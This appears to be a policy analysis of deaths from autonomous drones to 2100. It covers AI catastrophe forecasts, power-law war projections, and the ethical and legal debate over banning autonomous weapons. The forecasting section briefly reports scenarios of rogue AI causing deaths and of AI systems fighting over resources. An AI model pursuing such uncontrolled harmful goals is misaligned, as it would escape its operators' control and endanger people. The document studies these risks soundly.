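Forecasts that run to 2100 mostly concern catastrophes from AI, and people sometimes cite them in debates about autonomous weapons. The best known come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. According to a summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute, 88 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on mostly short-range questions, gave a median chance of 2.13% that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median among 30 AI experts was 12%.

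Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people. To kill that many in five years, drones would have to kill 160 million a year, roughly 760 to 1,800 times as many as they probably killed in 2025. They could kill two million people every year until 2100, about 150 million in total, and still be far below the threshold. The forecast therefore leaves out nearly every future in which drones kill a great many people.

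It also includes many futures in which drones kill nobody. When the teams discussed how AI might cause a catastrophe, they named nanobots, biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, and technologies that don't exist yet. The argument closest to a drone war was that AI systems might fight each other for resources and kill people as a side effect. Some participants countered that killing so many people would be extremely hard logistically, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions who live in remote places. The same logistical problem applies to Turchin's calculations about drones.

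The tournament's other results allow only a very rough estimate of the risk from conventional war. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 9.05%. Subtracting their figures for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters leaves about one percentage point for everything else, including a conventional war fought with drones. The estimate is rough because medians from separate questions don't have to add up, and because the institute asked about disease in a later survey. It also excludes any war that would not kill hundreds of millions of people.

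In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about catastrophes on the same scale and about smaller harms from AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also lists cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on AI models among the panel's topics, but not drones.

Markets on "rogue" AI exclude war. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* runs to 2100, but it leaves out deaths that result from human decisions in which AI is merely a tool, and gives war as an example. The AI must also do something its operators could not reasonably have predicted. These rules are sensible for a market about losing control of AI, because a drone that kills the soldiers it was sent to kill has done what its operators wanted. When a trader asked about Ukraine, the creator of Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will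 occur in 2025?* similarly answered that an autonomous weapon killing its intended target is not an incident.

Other questions cover different kinds of events. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* might include a drone that sank a ferry by mistake, but not one that sank a warship on purpose. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* includes weapons if AI is a primary cause of the deaths and they come from one incident or a linked chain. It also includes self-driving cars, and its creator has said that deaths from a whole fleet can add up over the years. Another Manifold market covers a lethal strike by generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots. A strike using ordinary image recognition, which most autonomous drones probably use, would not count.

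| Event | Date of forecast | Chance | Forecasters | Would an intended killing by an autonomous drone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | January 2025 | 75% | 135 | No |
| AI blamed for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | December 2025 or later | 73% | About 6 | Yes, as part of a large enough incident |
| Generative AI carries out a lethal strike before 2027 | March 2026 | 11% | About 5 | Only if the drone used generative AI |
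| Rogue AI causes a million deaths before 2100 | Undated | 78% | About 8 | No |

The 78% in the last row is for a threshold about 800 times lower than the one for the tournament's 2.13%, and it comes from about eight people betting play money.

### Track record

Few forecasts about autonomous weapons have reached their deadline. On Metaculus, 124 people answered *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*. Their median forecast was 38%, and the middle half of their answers fell between 25% and 64%. The question resolved "no" in January 2025. An event with a 38% chance fails to happen 62% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Checking the forecasters' calibration would take dozens of similar questions.

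Founders Pledge calls the result "a close one" because of reports of autonomous drones in Ukraine. But even if those reports are accurate, killing whichever soldiers an army finds is different from assassinating a chosen person.

Forecasters were clearly wrong on another question, about how many of the top 10 AI companies would pledge not to build such weapons. The 96 forecasters who answered Anthony's *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge* (2018) gave a combined forecast of 6.23 companies. Two had pledged when the question resolved that November, four months after it opened.

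Some questions may also resolve wrongly because the facts come out too late. The reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut took place around the middle of 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), but became public only two years later. If a platform had asked whether an autonomous drone would kill a soldier by the end of 2024, it would probably have resolved the question as "no" and scored its forecasters accordingly, although the right answer is still uncertain.

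One forecaster in Wehsener and colleagues separated the chance of an event from the chance that it would become public, on a question about whether artificial neural networks would become part of nuclear command systems by 2028. The forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of doing this and a 35% chance that it would become public if it happened, which makes a 21% chance of a "yes" on the question. For China the figures were 70% and 15%, which make about 11%. China's chance of a "yes" was therefore about half that of the United States, although the forecaster thought China more likely to do it. The question allowed ten more years for evidence to emerge. Autonomy in drones is also hard to confirm, since an army can change a drone's software without changing how it looks. Forecasters may therefore give a low probability because they expect armies to keep autonomy secret, rather than because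 they expect armies not to use it.

The small number of forecasters makes all of this harder to judge. The question about G20 countries had 17 forecasters in 2025. By comparison, as of June 2026, 468 people had forecast on Metaculus whether a future global catastrophe would come from an AI failure, and about 1,900 had forecast the arrival of general AI. More forecasters would make the median steadier, but they wouldn't fix a question that people interpret in different ways.

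Forecasts that run to 2100 have almost no track record. The Forecasting Research Institute has examined 38 short-range questions from its tournament that resolved by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them, and both clearly beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI. If they made the same mistake about drones, autonomous weapons might arrive sooner than they expect. Deaths would still depend heavily on which wars break out, and accuracy about software is little evidence that a forecaster can predict wars.

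For dates after 2030, the tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers because the outcomes would come too late to score. The fifth of the experts who did this best, only five people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the experts as a whole. Hadshar adds that superforecasters may have scored well because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. People who are good at guessing what colleagues think may also be good at short-range forecasting, but nobody has shown that this skill helps with forecasts over 70 years.

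## Projecting deaths to 2100 from the record of past wars

Researchers can estimate how many people wars will kill by 2100 from figures compiled for wars over the past two centuries. They can then project the strict count by multiplying that estimate by the share of war deaths that drones will cause, and by the share of drone deaths in which the machine chose the target. The results range from about 28,000 deaths to nearly eight million, so the projection is more useful for showing what the count depends on than for predicting it.

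### Richardson's rule

In the mid-20th century the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied the wars of 1820 to 1945. He found that wars broke out at random, with the same chance of a new one every year. Their death tolls followed a power law, which means that very large wars were rare but accounted for much of the killing.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both patterns with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and found that both fit the data well. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The smallest caused 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, caused 16.6 million. Clauset shows how strange a power law is by applying one to Americans' heights. If the average height stayed the same, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres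 tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

A simplified version of the rule gives the chance that a war causes more than x battle deaths:

- chance = (x ÷ 1,000) to the power of −(a − 1)

The number a determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. If a is 1.60, 25% of wars cause more than 10,000 battle deaths, 6% more than 100,000, 1.6% more than a million and 0.4% more than 10 million. Stephen Clare, who writes about the risk of war between great powers, and a colleague found seven published works that estimate a. The estimates range from 1.35 to 1.74 and average 1.60.

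If a war starts every two years on average from 2027 to 2100, the expected number of wars is 37. Multiplying 37 by the chance that a given war passes 10 million battle deaths gives n, the expected number of wars that large. If wars start at random, the chance of at least one such war is 1 − e^(−n).

| Value of a | Chance that a given war passes 10 million | Expected number among 37 wars | Chance of at least one by 2100 |
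|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 4.0% | 1.47 | 77% |
| 1.60 | 0.40% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1.74 | 0.11% | 0.04 | 4% |

The middle row probably understates the risk. The simplified formula applies the power law to all wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, but Clauset found that it holds only for the 51 of the 95 wars with at least 7,061. The formula therefore implies a median of about 3,200 battle deaths per war, well below the real median of 7,900. Using Clauset's threshold and his estimate of 1.53 for a raises the chance of at least one war with more than 10 million battle deaths from 14% to about 35%.

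Clauset puts the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War at 43% per century, or about a third by 2100. This estimate relies heavily on the Second World War itself, the only one of his 95 wars that was so large. If one in every 95 future wars is that large too, the chance is about 42% per century, even without fitting a curve to the sizes of past wars.

### Why the average depends on the largest possible war

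Multiplying the number of wars by the average number of deaths in each doesn't work here, because the formula has no finite average when a is below 2, as it is in all seven estimates. If a is 1.60, wars ten times larger are about a quarter as common, but each kills ten times as many people. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about two and a half times as much to the average as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. If a were above 2, large wars would become rare fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

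A war can't kill more people than are alive, so its death toll has a limit. The table shows how the average changes with the limit when a is 1.60. In the table, any war that would pass the limit kills exactly that many people.

| Most deaths possible in one war | Average per war | Total for 37 wars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 98,000 | 3.6 million |
| 100 million | 250,000 | 9.2 million |
| 1 billion | 630,000 | 23 million |
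| 8 billion | 1.4 million | 53 million |

No war has been larger than the Second World War, so we can't use past wars to determine which row is right. Anyone who gives an average death toll for the century has assumed a limit on the size of a war, even if they don't state it.

The same problem underlies a dispute about whether war could cause human extinction. In his book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated a 1 in 200 chance that a given war becomes twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance that it causes 8 billion deaths. Over 37 wars, the chances of at least one such war are 17% and 1.1%, respectively. Clare used Braumoeller's estimates to put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%.

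Vasco Grilo, who also writes about catastrophic risks, replied that this result depends on the power law. He fitted 111 types of curve to yearly war deaths as a share of the world's population. The power law gave an extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000 a year, almost the same as Clare's estimate, but the median risk across all the curves was about 1 in 16 trillion a year. Clare accepted that his own estimate was too high but thought Grilo's was far too low.

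Grilo is right that the power law isn't the only curve that could describe the sizes of wars. Clauset and two colleagues found in 2009 that some others fit about as well. But Grilo's median depends on which curves his software package happened to include, and few of them have a theoretical connection to war. The projection below leaves out wars larger than the Second World War, which makes it easier to calculate but ignores the deadliest cases.

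### How wars become large

A war can become large because it starts with heavy fighting, lasts a long time or escalates. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that escalation matters most. A war that kills 10,000 people every year kills 40,000 in four years, but if yearly deaths start at 10,000 and double each year, it kills 150,000. By their estimate, each additional year of a war carries about a 10% risk that yearly deaths will double and a 1% risk that they will rise tenfold or more.

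Very large civil wars tended to shrink, while large wars between states were as likely to grow as to shrink. The very largest civil wars are therefore rarer than Richardson's rule predicts. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a single country may run short of people to fight, or that rebels can't raise as many troops and resources as a state.

The evidence on wars between states is thinner, with 97 year-to-year changes compared with 1,415 for civil wars. To reproduce the sizes of wars between states, the researchers had to multiply the deaths in the first year by 20 and let the fighting escalate twice a year. Because they tried several versions, the good fit of this one is less convincing than that of their civil war model, which had no numbers to adjust.

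Even a good model leaves the size of a particular war very uncertain. In simulations of future civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most of the wars killed between 1,000 and a million people.

Civil wars have caused about half of all conflict deaths since 1989, and wars between states about one in eight, according to Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024). A projection based only on Richardson's rule would therefore leave out most war deaths in ordinary years. A better projection would use recorded yearly totals for those years and Richardson's rule only for the risk of a world war.

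### Yearly war deaths

The yearly totals come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts soldiers and civilians killed in fighting and massacres but not people who die of hunger or disease. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded about 244,600 such deaths in 2025, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. About 76,500 people died in attacks on civilians, mainly in Sudan, and 14,500 in fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels.

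Annual deaths from organized violence vary greatly. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) lists almost 75,600 deaths in 2019. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues) gives 310,000 for 2022 and 154,000 for 2023. From 1989 to 2025, conflicts killed 4.2 million people, an average of about 113,500 a year. Nearly a fifth of them died in Rwanda, most in the 1994 genocide.

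Researchers also revise the totals. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first counted almost 160,000 deaths for 2024, but OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives 187,000, 17% more. For Ukraine in 2025, The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine world’s deadliest conflict in 2025 despite US-brokered peace talks, analysis finds* (2025) reports ACLED's rival count of about 78,000. That count came out before the year ended, and ACLED calls its figures conservative.

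UCDP's total for the whole war in Ukraine is close to the low estimate above of 90,000 deaths from drones alone. If UCDP's count is nearly complete and drones caused 70 to 80% of the deaths in that war, drones killed about 69,000 to 83,000 people worldwide in 2025, roughly 30% of all war deaths. If the estimate of 90,000 to 210,000 is right, UCDP missed many deaths of every kind, and drones caused between a third and a half of all war deaths. We therefore know drones' share of war deaths somewhat better than the number of people they killed.

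The share could easily be lower in other wars, because gunmen who have captured a town can massacre its people without drones. UCDP recorded more than 60,000 civilian deaths in Sudan in 2025, according to the Arabic-language news site Lebanon24 (2026), while ACLED counted 2,670 deaths from drones there, a figure that includes fighters.

### The projection

The calculation covers the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 and has three steps:

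1. All war deaths = deaths per year × 74.
2. All-drone count = all war deaths × the share caused by drones.
3. Strict count = all-drone count × the autonomous share of those deaths.

In the low case, wars kill as many people each year as in 2019, drones cause 10% of those deaths, and autonomous drones cause 5% of the drone deaths. This could happen if the war in Ukraine ended, most killing elsewhere still involved guns and artillery, and armies kept people in charge of nearly all drone attacks.

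The middle case uses the average yearly death toll since 1989. It assumes that drones cause 40% of deaths, somewhat more than UCDP's figures imply for 2025, and that the autonomous share rises steadily from almost nothing in 2027 to 50% in 2100, averaging 25%.

In the high case, every year is like 2025, and drones cause 70% of deaths everywhere, as they reportedly do in Ukraine. The autonomous share reaches 75% in the mid-2050s and stays there, averaging 60% over the whole period.

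The last row adds one war the size of the Second World War to the middle case. All the totals are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts, and the shares are assumptions.

| Case | War deaths per year | All war deaths, 2027–2100 | Share caused by drones | All-drone count | Autonomous share | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75,600 | 5.6 million | 10% | 560,000 | 5% | 28,000 |
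| Middle | 113,500 | 8.4 million | 40% | 3.4 million | 25% | 840,000 |
| High | 244,600 | 18.1 million | 70% | 12.7 million | 60% | 7.6 million |
| Middle, plus a world war | 113,500, plus 16.6 million once | 25 million | 40% | 10 million | 25% | 2.5 million |

If software completed half of the remaining deadly attacks in the middle case, the broad count would be about 2.1 million.

The world war in the table adds 1.7 million deaths to the strict count, but it could add far more or far fewer. The 16.6 million battle deaths leave out civilians, and the Second World War killed around 65 million people in all. If drones caused 70% of the battle deaths and 60% of those were autonomous, as in the high case, the war would add 7 million. But if nuclear weapons caused most of the deaths, drones might cause much less than 40%.

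To see which input affects the death toll most, we can start from the middle case of 840,000 deaths and change one input at a time to its low or high value.

| Input changed | Strict count with the low value | Strict count with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 560,000 | 1.8 million |
| Share caused by drones | 210,000 | 1.5 million |
| Autonomous share | 170,000 | 2.0 million |

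The autonomous share changes the strict count most, by a factor of 12, and has the least evidence behind it. The share of deaths caused by drones changes the all-drone count most. A world war much larger than the last one could affect the counts more than any other input. With the middle case's shares, a war with ten times as many battle deaths as the last world war would add nearly 17 million deaths to the strict count.

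Deaths could fall outside the range set by the low and high cases. Armies might never use autonomous drones widely, which would put the strict count below 28,000. Deaths could also exceed the high case, since 2022 was deadlier than that case's typical year, and Lebanon24 reports that UCDP's provisional count for January to April 2026 was nearly double that for the same months of 2025.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

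Richardson's constant rate would be too pessimistic if the risk of war between states fell after 1945, as many scholars think it did. Clauset tested this on the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. One began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But when he simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He calculated that the slower pace would have to continue for about a century after 2003 to be convincing evidence of a lower risk.

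His test makes a decline hard to detect, because it counts a peaceful period anywhere in a simulated history. A simpler calculation gives moderate evidence of a decline. At the 1823 to 1939 rate, about ten such wars would have begun in the 64 years from 1940. Only five did, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 5% of the time. However, scholars chose the dividing date knowing that both world wars had begun before it.

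More recent figures weaken the case for a decline. Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in its records, which begin in 1946. A conflict needs only 25 deaths in a year to be counted, according to Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026), so not all of them are wars in Clauset's sense. But deaths have risen too. Rustad's *Conflict Trends* (2026), a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports more battle deaths in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

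Even a large fall in the number of wars would leave a substantial risk. If wars began half as often as the calculation assumes, the chance of one with more than 10 million battle deaths by 2100 would fall from 14% to 7%, or from 35% to 19% with Clauset's own estimates.

### Whether new weapons change the pattern

Clauset's data cover wars from the age of muskets to the age of guided missiles. He calls it a mystery that the pattern stayed so stable while weapons, populations and the number of states changed so much. This stability is a reason to doubt that autonomous drones alone will change the pattern.

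Clare thinks it is a mistake to treat all these wars as alike. He argues that a war across several continents was hardly possible before 1900, and about a third of the data comes from before then. Machine guns, bombers and global alliances then made much larger wars possible, and newer weapons may make still larger ones possible. Grilo replies that defences usually improve along with weapons, and that the share of the world's population that wars kill has shown no clear trend since 1400. Both arguments are plausible, and there have been too few very large wars to tell which is right.

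Autonomous weapons might affect civil wars more than wars between states. If large civil wars shrink because both sides run out of recruits, a force that needed fewer soldiers could keep up heavy fighting longer. The largest civil wars might then behave more like wars between states. This is speculation, because the data on escalation stop in 2008, before cheap armed drones spread.

### Deaths that would not otherwise have happened

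All the totals in the projection are gross figures, which include everyone drones kill, even people a shell or bullet would have killed otherwise. Added deaths are the number of people who die in wars with autonomous drones minus the number who would have died without the drones. Added deaths could be close to zero even if the gross count were in the millions, and they would be negative if the drones made wars less deadly.

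The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that drones mostly replace other weapons. Our World in Data estimates about 370,000 conflict deaths there since 1989, nearly all of them after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The average since the invasion is roughly 90,000 to 95,000 a year, about the same as UCDP's figure of 94,700 for 2025. Drones caused a small share of the deaths at the start of the war and probably most of them by 2025, yet the yearly total seems to have changed little.

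However, this comparison doesn't show what would have happened without drones. Ukraine was often short of artillery shells, so without drones it might have killed fewer Russian soldiers and lost more ground, and the war could have ended sooner or spread further west. The yearly totals also depend on how often each side attacks and how well UCDP can count the dead.

In the middle case, autonomous drones kill 840,000 people. If other weapons would have killed four-fifths of them anyway, the drones would add about 170,000 deaths. This assumes that the number and length of wars stay the same. If autonomous weapons made wars more frequent or longer, and so raised all war deaths by 10%, they would add another 840,000 deaths, many of them from artillery, bombs and rifles. A 10% reduction in all war deaths would instead save 840,000 people, as many as the drones kill in the middle case.

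If the chance of a war the size of the Second World War rose by five percentage points, expected battle deaths by 2100 would rise by 830,000, almost the same as the entire strict count in the middle case. A ban on autonomous drones might therefore save few lives if armies went back to using shells, but many if it made such a war even slightly less likely.

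## Arguments for and against international restrictions

Only some arguments about restricting autonomous drones depend on how many lives a ban would save. Someone who believes that a machine should never choose whom to kill would support a ban even if it saved nobody.

### Whether machines may decide to kill

The philosopher Peter Asaro and the Red Cross have both argued that people must make the decision to kill. They argue that an army may kill someone only if a person has judged the killing to be justified, and that software cannot make this judgement because it only matches sensor data to a profile. They conclude that armies must not let software choose whom to kill, however accurate it becomes. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, note that ethical critics object to handing the decision to machines, and not only to the mistakes they make.

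The American law professor Kenneth Anderson has replied that an official would have to tell a victim that a more accurate autonomous weapon would have spared them but offended their dignity. If pilots wrongly killed 20 civilians in every 1,000 attacks and software killed ten, keeping the pilots would mean ten more civilian deaths in every 1,000 attacks. Anyone who accepts the moral argument has to accept those deaths. Public tests of target recognition suggest that armies do not yet face this choice in towns, where software would probably make more mistakes than a careful pilot.

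Ordinary warfare also seems to break the first premise, since a gun crew shells a trench without seeing the people in it. A defender of the premise could answer that an officer judged that the trench held enemy soldiers at that hour, whereas nobody makes such a judgement about any particular place when a drone hunts across a district all afternoon. But that answer gives no reason to object to a drone that searches one trench for one minute. The moral argument is therefore a better reason to limit how long and how widely a weapon may search than to ban every attack in which software picks the target.

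### Who answers for a wrongful death

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in 2007 that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. In his view, the programmers could not foresee what the weapon would do, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He holds that an army can fight justly only if someone bears responsibility for each wrongful death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Other writers call this lack of anyone to blame the "responsibility gap".

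Suppose a commander launches a drone to attack military trucks, knowing from tests that it misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles as military, and it kills a farmer. To convict the commander of a war crime, prosecutors would usually have to prove something close to an intention to attack civilians, and knowing about the 1% error rate would probably not be enough.

The best reply to the objection that nobody is responsible for an autonomous drone's killings is that the commander is responsible for choosing to launch it, just as an officer is responsible for ordering an artillery barrage. Engineers who skipped a test or officials who bought a faulty weapon may share the blame. People can also go unpunished for killings with weapons under human control. The United States prosecuted nobody for shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims'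 families.

A treaty could similarly make the state that launches an autonomous weapon pay for every wrongful death, even if nobody proves a crime. This would compensate families without punishing anyone. The reply therefore weakens Sparrow's case for giving up the weapons. It also gives states a reason to require records, because a court can blame a commander only if it can find out what the commander knew and how the crew set the weapon.

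### Armed groups and repressive governments

Russell argues that autonomous weapons will be cheap and need few people to operate them, and that weapons states produce in bulk tend to reach armed groups and repressive governments through theft, capture or sale. He concludes that states should prevent mass production. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre lists four things that now discourage one person from killing another: technical difficulty, fear of being caught, physical danger and moral aversion. He thinks a programmable weapon would weaken or remove all four.

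A treaty binds only governments, however, and armed groups can adapt civilian drones and software, as gangs in Colombia and Mexico have already done with piloted drones. A ban on military production would do little to stop an assassin who needs one drone, but it would do more to prevent an attack on a city, which would require thousands of purpose-built weapons that only a large industry can supply.

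Autonomous weapons could help repressive governments crush protests, because they could replace soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. Soldiers joined protesters in Armenia in 2018, for example, and the Bolivian military urged President Evo Morales to resign in 2019. A new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would not cover this use, because the convention does not apply to riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. Human rights law would cover it, but a ruler prepared to massacre protesters is unlikely to obey that law.

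### Practice for governing more capable AI

Aguirre also argues that an agreement on autonomous weapons would be useful practice for limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Rival states may one day have to agree on such limits, and the necessary institutions and habits will take time to develop. Autonomous weapons present many of the same difficulties, including arms races, secrecy, military involvement and machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. Aguirre therefore wants states to start with these weapons, which he considers the easiest case because the public dislikes them and few companies profit from them.

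A critic replying to Aguirre doubted that autonomous weapons were an easy case for international agreement. He wrote that national security could create strong support for the weapons, and that military powers would find it harder to agree as the weapons became more useful in battle. He thought civilian matters such as supercomputing might be easier to agree on. He also worried that a ban would give governments practice in the wrong skill, because he wanted them to learn to develop advanced AI safely rather than to ban it. Aguirre answered that an agreement on something armies care little about would not prove much.

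The critic was right about the trend. When they made the argument in 2020, hardly any army depended on such software, but Russia and Ukraine now use terminal guidance every day and many companies sell it. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), which issued a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, some states have used the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to block progress for years. If governments fail to agree on restrictions there, they may conclude that a body bound by consensus cannot govern AI either.

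### Whether existing law is enough

The United States has long argued that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, and Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman have defended a similar view. International humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks and requires precautions, whatever the technology. A ban based on today's drones might forbid weapons that would spare civilians and fail to cover others that would endanger them. Under this view, states should apply the existing rules and work out the details in weapons reviews, military manuals and shared standards.

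The weakness of this position is that existing rules require attackers to take care but do not specify how well they must understand a weapon before using it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution all assume that attackers can foresee how a weapon will perform. It points out that armies are fielding AI before it has been tested to a universally agreed standard. It also argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use lack of time to excuse poor checks. The briefing is about software that advises commanders, but the same reasoning applies to a drone that attacks by itself.

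A treaty could add specific limits to general duties, as traffic law does. Drivers must take care, but they must also obey speed limits, which a court can enforce without deciding what a careful driver would have done. A rule that no weapon may search for more than 30 minutes would be just as easy to apply. Defenders of the American position can fairly answer that no fixed limit suits every setting, since 30 minutes is far too long above a market and needlessly short above an empty sea.

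### Verification

Many opponents of a ban think that only law-abiding states would obey it, which would give cheats an advantage. Whether a drone is autonomous depends largely on its software, which inspectors can't see from outside and an army can change in minutes. A government could show inspectors 10,000 drones that require human approval to attack, and the next day install software that lets them attack without it. It would also refuse to let inspectors read the code, because an enemy who learned how a weapon recognises tanks could use that knowledge to hide them.

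Inspectors would still have some evidence of whether a drone attacks without human approval. If it has no radio or cable link, like Russia's later V2Us, no operator can approve its attack after launch, although it may only be flying to fixed coordinates. States could also agree to make every armed drone record who approved each attack, and to show investigators the record after a suspicious death.

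Large-scale cheating would be harder to hide than a single attack. If an army made 1,000 forbidden attacks a month and 1% of its drones failed to explode and left readable memory, its enemy would collect evidence from ten drones a month. Ukrainian officials say they found unencrypted target-recognition code this way after the attacks on Zaporizhzhia. But an army that expected its drones to be inspected would encrypt their memory, and it could claim that the code was for terminal guidance. Verification would therefore probably expose a careless army that cheated thousands of times, but not a careful one that kept a secret stock of forbidden drones for a major war.

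Aguirre rejects the charge that campaigners want one side to disarm, arguing that a treaty would bind all its members. He finds it ironic that the United States limits its own autonomous weapons while opposing a treaty that would limit everyone else's. He overstates those limits, because the Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons but does not prohibit them.

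### States under attack

Ukraine provides the strongest case for letting a threatened country use autonomous drones. Autonomy would ease its shortage of soldiers and reduce the effects of Russian jamming. An invaded country may defend itself by any lawful means, and a ban would take a defence away from the people who need it most.

But the invader can use the same weapons, and Russia probably already does. If both armies gave them up, the defender would lose on balance only if it depended on them more. Most proposals would also let the defender keep much of its technology, including terminal guidance, drones on fibre-optic cables and automatic guns that shoot down incoming drones. This argument is much stronger against a treaty that only the defender obeys than against one that both sides obey. Ukraine would realistically be the only side obeying, because nobody can make Russia sign a treaty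 or keep to it.

### Lives that a ban might cost

A ban could also do harm if autonomous weapons would have reduced deaths. Software may eventually make fewer mistakes than pilots, and armies may lose machines instead of soldiers.

Aguirre's critic started from the 87,000 people a year who were then dying in wars that involved states. If automation cut that number by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives in 30 years. Aguirre replies that even a small rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit. He cites estimates of 0.5 to 20% for the chance that major powers will fight a nuclear war in the next few decades, and assumes that such a war would kill one to seven billion people. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its current level, the expected number of deaths would rise by between 500,000 and about 140 million.

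At the low end of Aguirre's range, the weapons would have to raise the risk of nuclear war by 13% of its current level to cancel out those 650,000 lives. At the high end, a rise of about 0.05% would be enough. The critic thought that the true values were near the low end and that a 10% rise was too pessimistic. The calculation shows how much depends on the weapons' effect on nuclear risk, but it doesn't show whether a ban would save lives, because nobody has measured that effect or the effect on ordinary war deaths.

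States could reduce the risk of a mistaken ban becoming permanent by agreeing to reconsider it after a fixed period. CCW members already hold a review conference every five years. But the CCW decides by consensus, so its members might find it as hard to lift a ban as to adopt one.

### What the public thinks

Public opinion is relevant to the legal argument because of the Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the dictates of the public conscience". openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* points out that social scientists can study how people feel about machines choosing targets, even if they cannot settle the debate's other questions.

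In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 26 countries about lethal autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reports that 61% opposed their use, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Opposition reached 78% in Turkey, while 50% of Indians and 41% of Israelis were in favour. Amnesty International reported majorities against the weapons in China (60%), Russia (59%) and the United States (52%). Of the opponents, 66% (about 40% of all respondents) said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable.

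Ipsos found that 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons in January 2017, and 62% in 28 countries did in December 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Amnesty described opposition as growing, but Ipsos surveyed a different set of countries each time, so the added countries may explain part of the rise. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for these polls and for a YouGov poll in October 2019, in which 73% of respondents in ten EU countries wanted their government to work towards a ban, as *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports.

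The newest international survey found less hostility. In January 2026 Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, on behalf of Jungherr and colleagues, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, the lowest score went to a system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. But the average was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but its remark about Britain makes sense only if the midpoint is 4.)

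The question's wording probably explains part of the difference from 2018, because it described a defence system that destroys "units" and did not mention killing. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a question about an offensive weapon would probably show a stronger link between people's moral objections and their answers. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose people have the most recent experience of drone warfare.

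#### How the question changes the answer

Recent American polls show the effect of wording more clearly. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll about "AI-enabled weapons", a term that includes weapons under full human control. In February 2026, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) let people choose between deploying AI-controlled weapons, only researching them and doing neither. In March, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) whether armies could ever let such weapons decide for themselves when to "take a human life". During both 2026 polls, the US government was in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons.

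| Question to Americans | In favour | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI-enabled weapons | 39% | 48% | Gallup, 2025 |
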